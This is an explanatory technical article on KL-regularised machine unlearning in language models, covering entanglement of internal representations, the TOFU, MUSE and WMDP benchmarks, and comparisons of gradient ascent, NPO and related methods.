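# KL-regularised machine unlearning and the entanglement of internal representations

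## Machine unlearning, KL divergence and shared representations

Machine unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if chosen material had never been in its training data. For large language models, this usually means a short extra round of training in which one part of the loss pushes the model away from the material to forget and another part keeps its behaviour steady on everything else. The second part is often a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their original values. This penalty acts only on outputs. Inside the network, the material to forget and the material to keep may share the same activations and weights, a condition called entanglement. Researchers disagree about whether controlling the outputs is enough when this happens.

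Privacy was the original reason for machine unlearning. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, and a language model can repeat such data from its training text. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng et al., 2024) describes a typical case in which a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article wants a model to stop answering questions about them. Copyright is another reason, and *MUSE* (Lee, Huang et al., 2024) cites lawsuits against AI companies over protected works. A third reason is to remove hazardous knowledge, though in this case nobody files a request. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) proposes that developers remove knowledge that helps with biological, chemical and cyber attacks before they release a model, so that a user who gets past its refusals still can't obtain anything useful for such attacks.

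### Retraining as the standard

The sure way to remove data from a model is to train a new one from scratch without that data. The literature therefore defines successful unlearning by comparison with this retrained model. The examples to remove form the forget set, and the rest of the training data, or a sample of it, forms the retain set. The reference model is a frozen copy of the original model from before unlearning.

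Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, give the formal version. Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the data), so retraining produces a probability distribution over models rather than one model. Let $R$ be the random outcome of retraining and $U$ the random outcome of the unlearning algorithm. The algorithm is an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearner if, for every set $B$ of possible models,

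$$\Pr[U\in B]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[R\in B]+\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[R\in B]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[U\in B]+\delta .$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, no property of the resulting model can be more than about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than under the other. When both are zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact. All other unlearning is approximate, and for most approximate methods the values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are unknown.

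This definition concerns the weights. Lee and colleagues use a looser one, under which the unlearned model should score about the same as the retrained model on any evaluation. Two models with quite different internals can then both count as successes if they behave alike, and much of the later dispute is about whether that is acceptable.

Retraining is also what unlearning methods are meant to avoid. Zhao and colleagues note that the only known exact methods for neural networks retrain either the whole model or the affected members of an ensemble, and in the worst case the ensemble saves almost no computation. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to the rising cost of training, which rules out retraining for each deletion request. Requests also keep arriving. Lee and colleagues give the example of two people who ask for deletion 31 days apart under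 a rule that allows 30 days for each request. The developer cannot batch the requests and has to unlearn twice, the second time from an already altered model.

Researchers still need a retrained model to compare against, but they usually repeat only part of the training. They fine-tune an existing language model (train it briefly on further text) on the forget and retain sets, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the retain set alone. This second copy is the "retrained" model in most of these experiments. The method can't be used for hazardous knowledge, because a model picks that up from scattered passages in its original training text that nobody has listed.

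### Outputs and hidden representations

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of activations for every token, called the hidden representation. It uses the last layer's vector to compute a score for each entry in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities are the next-token distribution, which is the model's output. The small models trained in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) have 16 layers, 1,024 numbers in each hidden vector and 50,257 vocabulary entries.

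An unlearning loss can apply to the model's output or to its hidden vectors. Gradient ascent, the simplest method, applies to the output. It updates the weights to make the forget set less probable, and without a constraint the model soon produces gibberish. A KL penalty on the retain set also applies to the output. Other methods set targets for the hidden vectors directly.

### KL divergence and its two orders

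For two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same tokens, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ is the average extra surprise, in nats, for someone who predicts with $q$ when the tokens follow $p$. A nat is the unit of information based on the natural logarithm, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are identical.

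Take a vocabulary of three tokens, with $p=(0.7,\,0.2,\,0.1)$ and $q=(0.5,\,0.3,\,0.2)$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.5}+0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.3}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.2}\approx 0.236-0.081-0.069\approx 0.085 .$$

Individual terms can be negative, though the sum cannot. Swapping the two gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\approx -0.168+0.122+0.139\approx 0.092 .$$

The order makes little difference here because $p$ and $q$ are close, but it makes a large difference when one distribution gives almost no probability to a token that is reasonably likely under the other. If unlearning changes the same reference distribution $p$ to $q=(0.75,\,0.249,\,0.001)$, the third token's probability falls from 0.1 to 0.001. With the reference model first, the divergence is about 0.37 nats. The third token alone contributes 0.46, and the other two terms are slightly negative. With the new model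 first, the divergence is only about 0.10 nats, because the third token's term has a weight of 0.001.

$\mathrm{KL}(\text{reference}\,\|\,\text{new})$ is large when the new model gives almost no probability to a token that had substantial probability under the reference model, and it is infinite if the new probability is exactly zero. The opposite order, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{reference})$, is large when the new model gives substantial probability to a token that was nearly impossible under the reference model. It penalises the new model fairly lightly for narrowing its choice to a few of the reference model's most probable tokens. Maini and colleagues put the reference model first in the KL method that they test.

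### Entanglement and residual knowledge

Wybitul and colleagues define entanglement as the degree to which the retain and forget domains share representations, processing pathways or parameters in the network. Residual knowledge, by contrast, is information about the forget set that someone could still read or recover from the model after unlearning. Discussions of unlearning often conflate the two, as if separating the domains were the same as removing the forget-set information.

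A clear counterexample comes from Wybitul and colleagues, who trained six models on English Wikipedia. They used a procedure that steers what a model learns from biology articles into a small reserved group of weights, and applied it to varying degrees. In the models with the most of this treatment, biology text and other text produce clearly different hidden vectors, so entanglement is low. Before any unlearning, though, these models still have full knowledge of the biology in the forget set, because the experimenters left the reserved weights in place.

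The opposite combination is just as possible, and retraining can produce it. Suppose that a model has never seen a single fact about some invented novelist. A question about that novelist's favourite genre still has nearly the same words and the same form as a question about any other novelist, and the model will probably give the two questions similar hidden vectors. It has no residual knowledge of the novelist and plenty of overlap between forget and retain inputs. An unlearning method that drives the forget inputs into a far corner of the representation space moves the model away from what retraining would have given, at least in this respect. (Whether that does any harm is a separate question.)

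*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) measures how strongly each fact in a language model connects to other facts (its entanglement) and compares this with how well the model recalls the fact. Before unlearning, models recalled more entangled facts better, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After gradient ascent with a KL penalty, the correlation was negative in all eight combinations of subject and model, averaging −0.14 to −0.25, so facts that had been more entangled tended to be recalled less well. After Who's Harry Potter, a method that fine-tunes the model on generic substitutes for the material to be forgotten, the correlation was weaker than before unlearning but still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33.

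The study's explanation is that a well-connected fact shares its weights with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent repeatedly changes those weights. That sounds plausible, but the correlations are weak. "Entanglement" here also means links among facts, many of which are meant to be forgotten together, whereas most of the dispute concerns overlap between forget and retain material. The result does establish that the same starting entanglement can go with more surviving knowledge under one method and less under another, so measuring entanglement is no substitute for measuring how much knowledge survives.

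### Three measures of overlap

To measure entanglement, researchers run forget and retain examples through the model, keep one vector per example and compare the two sets of vectors. Zhao and colleagues, who worked with image classifiers, took the vector from the layer just before the output. For language models, Wybitul and colleagues average the last layer's hidden vectors over all the tokens of a passage and scale the result to length one. An average over a long passage presumably reflects topic and style more than any particular fact, which is another reason to distinguish overlap in representations from what the model knows.

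The variance entanglement score, which Zhao and colleagues introduced, divides the spread within the two groups by the distance of their means from the overall mean:

$$\mathrm{ES}=\frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\|\phi_i-\mu_R\|^2+\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j\in F}\|\phi_j-\mu_F\|^2}{\frac12\left(\|\mu_R-\mu\|^2+\|\mu_F-\mu\|^2\right)} .$$

Here $R$ and $F$ are the retain and forget sets, $\phi_i$ is the vector of example $i$, $\mu_R$ and $\mu_F$ are the two group means, and $\mu$ is the mean of all the examples. A higher score means more entanglement. If the sets are equal in size and each has a spread of 1, the score is 2 when the means are 2 apart and 32 when they are 0.5 apart.

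Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, use the same formula without the ½, so their scores are half what Zhao and colleagues would report for the same vectors. Even after correcting for that, scores are hard to compare across studies. Zhao and colleagues built forget sets from the CIFAR-10 image dataset with scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612, which they called low, medium and high. Tang and Khanna report 22.3 for a language model that had unlearned invented biographies, and 0.36 for another that had unlearned the Harry Potter books with the same method. The two models differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the texts. The biographies have the same format in the forget and retain sets, while the Harry Potter forget set is novels and its retain set is pages from a fan encyclopedia. Comparisons make sense within one dataset, before and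 after some change.

The score can also fail to reflect a clear separation between the groups, because it depends only on their means and total spreads. If the forget vectors formed a ring around the retain vectors, the two means would coincide and the score would be infinite, even though the groups would be easy to tell apart.

Two other measures address this shortcoming. Maximum mean discrepancy uses a function called a kernel to describe each point by its similarity to other points, then takes the distance between the two groups' averages. This captures differences in shape as well as position. The Wasserstein distance measures how far points must move, on average, to turn one cloud into the other when they are matched to keep that movement as small as possible. For both measures, a higher value means less entanglement, the reverse of the variance score. The Wasserstein distance is hard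 to estimate for vectors with a thousand or more dimensions, so Wybitul and colleagues project the clouds onto 512 random directions and average the squared Wasserstein distances along them.

### The benchmarks and their scores

Most experiments on unlearning in language models use one of three public test sets. TOFU, from Maini and colleagues, contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. GPT-4 generated the authors, so a model can have learned about them only from the benchmark's fine-tuning data. The task is to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data) and keep the rest. The benchmark also includes questions about real authors and general world facts to measure how far any damage spreads.

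TOFU's main scores build on the truth ratio. For each question there is a paraphrase of the correct answer and a set of five wrong answers in the same form, for instance one that gives an author's genre as romance where the truth is historical fiction. The truth ratio is the average probability of the wrong answers divided by the probability of the paraphrase, with every probability adjusted for the length of the answer. A model that learned the fact should have a low ratio, and a model that never did should be somewhere near 1. (Some caution is needed across papers: Dorna and colleagues redefine the truth ratio so that a high value means more knowledge.)

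*Forget quality* is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the unlearned model's truth ratios on the forget set with the retrained model's. The test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. A high p-value means that the test did not detect a difference between the two models, with 0.05 as the usual threshold. Maini and colleagues got a value of about $2\times10^{-19}$ when they compared a model trained on all the data with one trained without the forget set.

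*Model utility* measures what the model can still do. On each of the three other question sets (retained authors, real authors, world facts), TOFU records the probability of the correct answer, the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and a rescaled truth ratio. Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, so one low score can reduce it sharply. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.31.

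*Extraction strength* measures how easily a model completes a text from memory. Dorna and colleagues added it to both TOFU and MUSE, and define it as

$$\mathrm{ES}_{\text{extract}}=1-\frac{k}{|y|},$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the text in tokens and $k$ is the length of the shortest opening from which the model produces all the rest correctly. If a model needs the first 10 tokens of a 40-token answer, its extraction strength is 0.75. On TOFU, Tang and Khanna report 0.89 for a three-billion-parameter model before unlearning. After five different methods that act on the outputs, they report values between 0.06 and 0.12 for a model of the same size.

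MUSE, a benchmark from Lee and colleagues, uses real text to test whether a model can forget BBC news articles in one half, and the Harry Potter books in the other while keeping what it learned from the fan encyclopedia. Three of its six criteria concern the people who want their data removed. The model should not reproduce the text word for word, answer questions about its content, or reveal that the text was in the training data. The other three concern the developer and cover how well the model keeps its other abilities, how it handles large forget sets, and what happens after several requests in a row.

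The score for the third of the data owners' criteria is *privacy leakage*, or PrivLeak. It rests on a membership inference attack, a test that guesses from a model's probabilities whether a given text was in its training data. Let the AUC be the chance that a random text from the forget set looks less familiar to the model than a random text that it never saw. For a retrained model both texts are new, so the AUC is about 0.5. Then

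$$\mathrm{PrivLeak}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}},$$

which papers usually give as a percentage. The ideal is zero. A negative value means that the forget set still looks familiar, so the model has unlearned too little. A positive value means that the forget set looks stranger than text the model never saw, which also gives the secret away.

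The sign of PrivLeak depends on how aggressively unlearning is applied as well as on the method. On the news half of MUSE, *GROM* (2026), a proposal for unlearning without gradient-based training, reports values above +100 for two established methods, gradient difference and negative preference optimisation. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, while negative preference optimisation is a gentler variant of gradient ascent. Tang and Khanna report −88 and −93 for the same two methods on the same data. The discrepancy is most likely due to different training settings, so a single PrivLeak figure is weak evidence about a method in general.

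The third test set, WMDP, from Li and colleagues, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, the questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing should get about 25% right. Unlearning aims to lower accuracy towards that level without changing scores on general tests. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks what an attacker would need, but they do not take a high score as proof of danger, because a model may know the parts and be unable to combine them. WMDP works on ordinary released models, which have no retrained counterpart to compare against, so Tang and Khanna use the 25% guessing rate instead. This is a stricter target than retraining would set if a model could work out some of the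 answers from the knowledge it is meant to keep.

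## How a KL penalty on retained text limits damage

Most KL penalties in unlearning serve to restrain gradient ascent, so it helps to start with what ascent does without one. Take an input $x$ from the forget set with the answer $y$. The training loss is $\ell=-\ln q(y\mid x)$, where $q$ is the current model's probability. Ordinary training changes the weights $\theta$ to lower this loss. Gradient ascent changes them to raise it:

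$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell ,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

### Why ascent collapses

Ordinary training slows down by itself, because the loss can't go below zero and the gradient fades as the model becomes nearly certain of the correct answer. In gradient ascent, the loss goes to infinity as the probability of the answer goes to zero, and the gradient doesn't fade. For a token $y$ with probability $q_y$, the absolute values of the gradient on the logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities) add up to $2(1-q_y)$. This sum is 0.02 when the token's probability is 0.99, 1 when it is 0.5, and almost 2 when it is near zero. The gradient is therefore weakest on text that the model has memorised well and strongest on text that it has already forgotten.

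In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) proved that, for a simple logistic model, gradient ascent changes the scores on the forget set in proportion to the number of steps. They call the result catastrophic collapse. In their TOFU runs, model utility soon dropped to zero, and forget quality improved only briefly before falling too.

The damage spreads to other text because the weights are shared. *Confess What You Know* (2026) gives the first-order formula. If $g_F$ is the gradient of the loss on the forget set and $g_D$ the gradient on some other dataset, *Confess What You Know* (2026) approximates the rise in the second loss after one ascent step as

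$$\Delta L_D\approx \eta\; g_F\cdot g_D .$$

The product is zero when the two kinds of text depend on different weights. It is positive when they depend on the same weights in the same way, and forgetting one then makes the model worse at the other.

*Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) reports both problems when plain gradient ascent was run on OPT-1.3B, a small language model, with harmful questions and answers as the forget set. After about 200 batches, the loss on the forget set was above 60, but the model still gave harmful answers. After about 1,000 batches, it answered harmful questions with whitespace or nonsense, but it also answered ordinary questions with nonsense. Asked which language all people in Europe speak, it repeated the label "Answer" over and over.

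### The penalty in LLMU and TOFU

Yao and colleagues responded with a method, later called LLMU, that sums three losses with adjustable weights. The first applies gradient ascent to the forget answers, the second trains the model to give random, unrelated answers to the forget prompts, and the third is a KL penalty on normal text, with the original model as the first argument. They chose this order because it forces the new model to cover all outputs to which the original model gives high probability.

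The goal was to stop harmful output, so nonsense was an acceptable answer to a harmful prompt, and the model did not have to resemble a retrained one. With only the ascent and KL terms, Llama 2 7B's rate of harmful answers fell from 54% to 2% on the prompts used for unlearning and from 51.5% to 1% on new ones. Its answers to ordinary questions got worse, falling from −3.34 to −4.25 on an automatic quality score, while the two smaller models changed much less. These results include no run without the KL term, so they don't show how much of the protection came from it.

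Maini and colleagues simplified this for TOFU. Their method, KL minimisation, has the objective

$$L_{\mathrm{KL}}=-L(S_F,\theta)+\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i\ge 2}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{s,i}\,\|\,q_{s,i}\big)\right].$$

$L(S_F,\theta)$ is the average loss on the forget set, and the minus sign means that minimising the objective performs gradient ascent on this loss. In the second part, $s$ is a retained text of $n_s$ tokens, and $\mathbb{E}_s$ is the average over the retain set. At each position $i$, the reference model and the current model predict the next token from the tokens before it, giving the distributions $p_{s,i}$ and $q_{s,i}$ respectively, and the objective averages the divergence between them. To keep the computation proportional to the size of the forget set, Maini and colleagues sampled one retained example for each forget example.

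Some papers reverse the order but still call the penalty "KL". *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls reference-first the standard choice, but *SEPS* (2025) and Klochkov's *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) put the current model first. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversed version to Yao and colleagues, whose own formula has the reference first. Readers therefore can't tell from the label "KL" in a results table which penalty the experimenters used.

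The usual alternative is ordinary cross-entropy on the retained text, as in gradient difference. The two losses differ in their targets. Cross-entropy raises the probability of the token that actually comes next, and its gradient on the logit of token $k$ is $q_k-1$ for that token and $q_k$ for every other. For the KL penalty, let $p$ be the reference distribution and $z$ the current logits. Then

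$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln p_i-\sum_i p_i z_i+\ln\sum_j e^{z_j},\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_k}=q_k-p_k .$$

Suppose the reference model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second token comes next in the text. Before any unlearning, the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the logits is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1), so cross-entropy training would keep fitting the model to the retained text. The KL gradient is (0, 0, 0) because the model still matches the reference. The KL penalty preserves the model's uncertainty and errors along with its knowledge, and it constrains the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at each position instead of only one token's probability.

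### What the penalty does to an update

Since $q=p$ at the start, the penalty has zero gradient and the forget loss alone determines the first update. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unlearning That Lasts* that this imbalance can do lasting harm. When they used a KL loss to train the model towards a fixed refusal on the forget set, response quality dropped early and did not recover. The early harm may be less severe in TOFU's version, because ascent on memorised text starts with a small gradient, whereas their forget loss starts with a large one.

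For small changes, the effect of the penalty has a simple form. Let $d$ be the change in the weights. At $d=0$ the KL is zero and so is its slope, which leaves the quadratic term:

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,d^{\top}F\,d,\qquad F=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} J_n\,\big(\mathrm{diag}(p_n)-p_np_n^{\top}\big)\,J_n^{\top}.$$

The sum runs over $N$ token positions in the retained text, and $J_n$ contains the derivatives of the logits at position $n$ with respect to the weights. $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which is large in directions where changing the weights alters the predictions on retained text and zero where it doesn't. Klochkov gives this result for the reversed penalty, but the quadratic term is the same in both orders.

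Now let $g$ be the gradient of the forget loss and $w$ the weight on the penalty. Unlearning then minimises

$$-g^{\top}d+\frac{w}{2}\,d^{\top}F\,d ,$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives the best step, $d=F^{-1}g/w$. (This requires an invertible $F$. Klochkov adds a small constant to the diagonal.) Plain ascent moves along $g$. The penalised step divides by $F$, which shortens the movement in directions that retained text depends on and lengthens it in the others. Optimisers call this a natural gradient step.

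Suppose a model has two weights. Let $g=(1,1)$, so the forget loss is equally sensitive to both, and let $F=\mathrm{diag}(4,\,0.25)$, so predictions on retained text are much more sensitive to the first. With a penalty coefficient of $w=10$, the step is $(0.025,\,0.4)$, which raises the forget loss by 0.425 and produces a KL of about 0.021 nats on retained text. A plain ascent step with the same KL would be $(0.1,\,0.1)$ and would raise the forget loss by only 0.2, less than half as much.

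If the second weight is instead as important to retained text as the first, with $F=\mathrm{diag}(4,\,4)$, the same KL budget allows a rise of only about 0.146. The penalised step also points in the same direction as plain ascent, because a step of a given length raises the KL equally in every direction. The penalty can still shrink the step, but a smaller learning rate would too.

So the penalty steers the update away from the directions that the forget text and retained text share. It does not reduce this overlap, because no term in the objective rewards separating the two. If this explanation is right, heavily entangled models should lose more retained knowledge for the same amount of forgetting. Wybitul and colleagues trained models with different degrees of entanglement, and this prediction can be tested directly on them.

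The quadratic form makes the method look safer than it is, because it gives the objective a minimum that the real objective may not have. If the weights let the model change its outputs on forget text without changing them on retained text, the loss on the forget set can rise without limit while the KL on the retain set stays near zero. The penalty is computed only on retained text, so it would not stop this.

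### TOFU's results and what the KL term adds

Maini and colleagues tested KL minimisation in early 2024 on Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5. They compared it with plain ascent, gradient difference and a method that trains the model to answer "I don't know". All four did badly. When Llama had to forget 1% of the invented authors, its utility looked stable but its forget quality never rose above 0.01, short of the usual threshold of 0.05. With 5% or 10% of the authors, utility fell steeply under every method. After two passes over the forget set with KL minimisation, Llama's answer to a question about one author's future career began plausibly but ended in "running running running".

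At least under gradient difference, the damage was greater on material more similar to the forgotten text. As Llama unlearned 5% of the invented authors, its answers about the retained ones deteriorated sharply, those about real authors less so, and those about general world facts hardly at all. The inner-product formula would predict this pattern if similar questions rely on the same weights.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran gradient ascent with and without the KL penalty in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*. On TOFU, the penalty made almost no difference. Utility fell from 0.62 to 0.53 with the penalty and 0.52 without it when the model was made to forget 1% of the authors, to 0.35 and 0.37 for 5%, and to 0.05 and 0 for 10%. The penalty helped much more in a second experiment, which made Mistral-7B forget a Harry Potter book and used ordinary web text as the retain set. Average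 accuracy on six general tests fell from 66.9% to 35.6% without the penalty, but only to 55.4% with it.

The contrast fits the two-weight example. TOFU's forget and retain sets are the same kind of text about the same kind of people, while a novel and a sample of web pages have much less in common, so an update can more easily leave the model's predictions on the retained text unchanged. But the experiments also differ in model, retain data and measure of damage, so overlap is only one possible reason for the contrast.

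### Negative preference optimisation

If the penalty can't stop the forget loss from running away, the obvious remedy is to change the forget loss. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), from Zhang and colleagues, adapts a method for training models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It treats each forget answer as rejected and drops the preferred one:

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\left(1+\left(\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

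Here $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of the whole answer under the reference and current models, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient from ascent multiplied, for each example, by

$$W=\frac{2q^{\beta}}{q^{\beta}+p^{\beta}} .$$

The factor $W$ is 1 at the start and approaches 0 as the model forgets the example. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and an answer has 40 tokens. Once the probability of every token has halved, $W$ is about 0.12. Once it has fallen to a quarter of its starting value, $W$ is below 0.01, and NPO has almost stopped pushing down the probability of that answer. As $\beta$ approaches zero, this slowdown disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

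In the logistic model where ascent drifts in proportion to the number of steps, Zhang and colleagues proved that NPO drifts only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. In their TOFU experiments, only the NPO variants exceeded a forget quality of 0.05 when the model had to forget 5% of the authors. Ji and colleagues later reached 0.14 on the same task using ascent with a KL penalty, but utility fell to 0.35. In Zhang and colleagues' 10% task, only NPO plus cross-entropy on the retain set exceeded 0.05 while keeping most of the model's utility. Raising the weight of the cross-entropy term from 0 to 2 improved both forget quality and utility, but raising it further to 5 reduced forget quality. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain term preserves the form of the answers while NPO removes the facts, which is close to what retraining does.

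They also measured the KL divergence between the models' original and current predictions on the forget set during training. Under ascent, with or without cross-entropy on the retain set, it grew very rapidly. Under NPO it grew slowly and then levelled off, and the NPO models gave fluent answers with wrong content. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a moderate, stable divergence is better than a large one, and that unlearning should not maximise it the way an earlier method did.

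This observation comes from methods that also differ in other ways. Zhang and colleagues did not set the divergence to several levels and compare the results, so the best value is unknown. The conclusion is still plausible, because a retrained model would write grammatical sentences even about an author missing from its training data. Most of its next-word predictions should therefore stay fairly close to the original model's.

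### Rankings in 2025 and 2026

In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning*, Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran the older methods on TOFU alongside their own. Their method trains the model to imitate a copy of itself with smoothed attention on the forget set, and they paired it with the same two retain losses. The table gives the utility score and then the forgetting score for each method, both on a scale from 0 to 100.

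| Method | 1% of authors | 5% of authors | 10% of authors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 75.8 / 3.1 | 75.9 / 3.2 | 75.9 / 3.2 |
| Ascent + cross-entropy | 66.6 / 69.5 | 29.3 / 3.9 | 50.3 / 0.0 |
| Ascent + KL | 67.8 / 68.7 | 20.1 / 5.4 | 54.4 / 11.2 |
| NPO + cross-entropy | 64.1 / 71.1 | 56.6 / 73.3 | 56.6 / 73.0 |
| NPO + KL | 64.2 / 70.7 | 57.7 / 73.4 | 57.0 / 70.4 |
| Attention smoothing + KL | 77.1 / 83.1 | 74.2 / 77.8 | 73.3 / 78.2 |

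These scores are not comparable with those in TOFU. The forgetting score partly measures how varied the output is, so a model that repeats one word scores near zero. The very low values for gradient ascent probably reflect gibberish more than knowledge that survived unlearning.

TOFU's KL minimisation keeps up with NPO on the smallest task but is far behind on the other two. The last row shows that the KL penalty isn't the cause, because the same penalty with a different forget loss gives a utility of 74 on the middle task. Preference training towards "I don't know", also with the KL penalty, gave a utility of 0. With the retain loss held fixed, then, the choice of forget loss decides most of the outcome.

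Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *LUME*, found a similar order on a different benchmark, made up of invented short stories, invented biographies with personal details, and real biographies. They tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects. Plain ascent reduced general ability the most, followed by ascent with a KL penalty, gradient difference and NPO. None of the four methods made the model forget the target texts while preserving the retained ones. NPO changes the model more gently, but after ten epochs a membership inference attack could still identify the biographies it was meant to forget as training data, whereas under ascent with a KL penalty the attack had dropped to chance.

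It is unclear whether KL protects better than cross-entropy. Yao and colleagues found that cross-entropy alone did not preserve normal performance well and that KL worked best. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025), which uses gradients to estimate how each loss affects retained knowledge, found that KL protected better when combined with NPO and recommends KL as the default. But cross-entropy did better in *LUME* and in one of Ji and colleagues' tests, where NPO on 10% of TOFU ended with a utility of 0.53 with cross-entropy and 0.32 with KL. In the table above, the two are nearly equal under NPO. These differences could easily come from the weight on each term, which Ji and colleagues fixed at 1 for both.

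### What the retain set leaves out

A KL penalty protects only the predictions it is computed on. Some directions in weight space have no effect on predictions for the retained text but do affect the model's other knowledge. The Fisher matrix $F$ is zero along these directions, so the penalty does not restrict movement along them, and the penalised step favours them. With a retain set of a few hundred or a few thousand passages, a model with billions of weights will have many such directions.

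In an example from Ji and colleagues, the forget set covered Isaac Newton, the retain set covered Aristotle, and neither covered the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. They applied gradient ascent with a KL penalty and asked the model when and where each man was born. After five epochs it declined to answer about Newton, as intended, and still answered correctly about Aristotle, but it could no longer give Hinton's date or place of birth. After ten epochs all three answers broke down into repetitions of the word "Christmas", which came from Newton's date of birth.

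Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, measured the same effect on a larger scale. To remove biology from Zephyr-7B, they used LLMU without its random-answer term, which leaves gradient ascent and the KL penalty. The forget set was Wikipedia articles on biology, and the retain set was articles on history, physics and philosophy. On general web text, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) rose from 7.9 to about 2.1 billion. A model that guessed at random would have a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary, which is in the tens of thousands, so the unlearned model was giving almost no probability to many of the words that came next.

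The damage varied a good deal. Llama-3-8B's perplexity rose from 13.6 to 2,870 on the biology task, but only to 25.7 when the target was the hazardous knowledge in WMDP. Even then, its MMLU accuracy fell from 65.1% to 51.2%. Doshi and Stickland note that results varied greatly between checkpoints, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But a method that acts on hidden vectors instead of outputs raised Zephyr's perplexity on the biology task only to 10.3, so damage on this scale was avoidable.

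The choice of retained text therefore matters. Yao and colleagues advise using the same format as the forget set, because if the forget set consists of questions and the retain set of book passages, the model can learn to respond to any question with nonsense. Maini and colleagues expect text close in meaning to the forget set to work best, but warn that finding it outside a benchmark will be a separate problem. Klochkov instead uses a broad sample of web text like that used in pretraining, drawing a fresh batch at every step. Such text covers more of the model's knowledge, and a developer can reuse it for the next deletion request.

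Klochkov combined this with a reference model that slowly follows the current one, and tested several variants on MUSE. One variant reduced the model's ability to answer questions about the forgotten texts without a dramatic loss on MUSE's own measure of retained knowledge. However, the model's MMLU score fell despite the broader text, a loss that MUSE's retain questions did not show.

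## The view that matching output distributions is enough

A KL penalty acts only on outputs. On one view this is no defect, because unlearning itself is a goal about outputs: the model should answer as it would have answered without the forget set. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, write this goal as an equation. Let $r(\cdot\mid x)$ be the retrained model's distribution over answers to a prompt $x$, and $q(\cdot\mid x)$ the unlearned model's. Unlearning succeeds when

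$$q(\cdot\mid x)=r(\cdot\mid x)$$

for every prompt of interest. Hidden representations do not appear in the equation.

### The argument from behavioural equivalence

One reason to judge unlearning by outputs alone is that most users of a language model never see its internal representations. A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, and its users send text and get text back, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens. If two hosted models had the same output distribution for every prompt, no user could tell them apart. One of them might still store something about the forget set, but no user could extract it. That seems to be all that matters to a person who fears that a chatbot will reveal a private fact.

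The other reason is that a retrained model may itself give forget and retain inputs similar hidden vectors, as in the earlier example of the invented novelist. A test for overlap could then fail even a retrained model. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint*, give an extreme example. The forget set says that X is born in Y, and the retain set says that the birthplace of X is Y. A retrained model will do well on the first sentence because it learned from the second. Liu and colleagues did not measure a retrained model's hidden vectors, so the similarity is plausible rather than demonstrated. If it holds, some overlap is normal in any model that generalises, and finding it in an unlearned model is no proof of failure. (It could still make unlearning harder, which is a different claim.)

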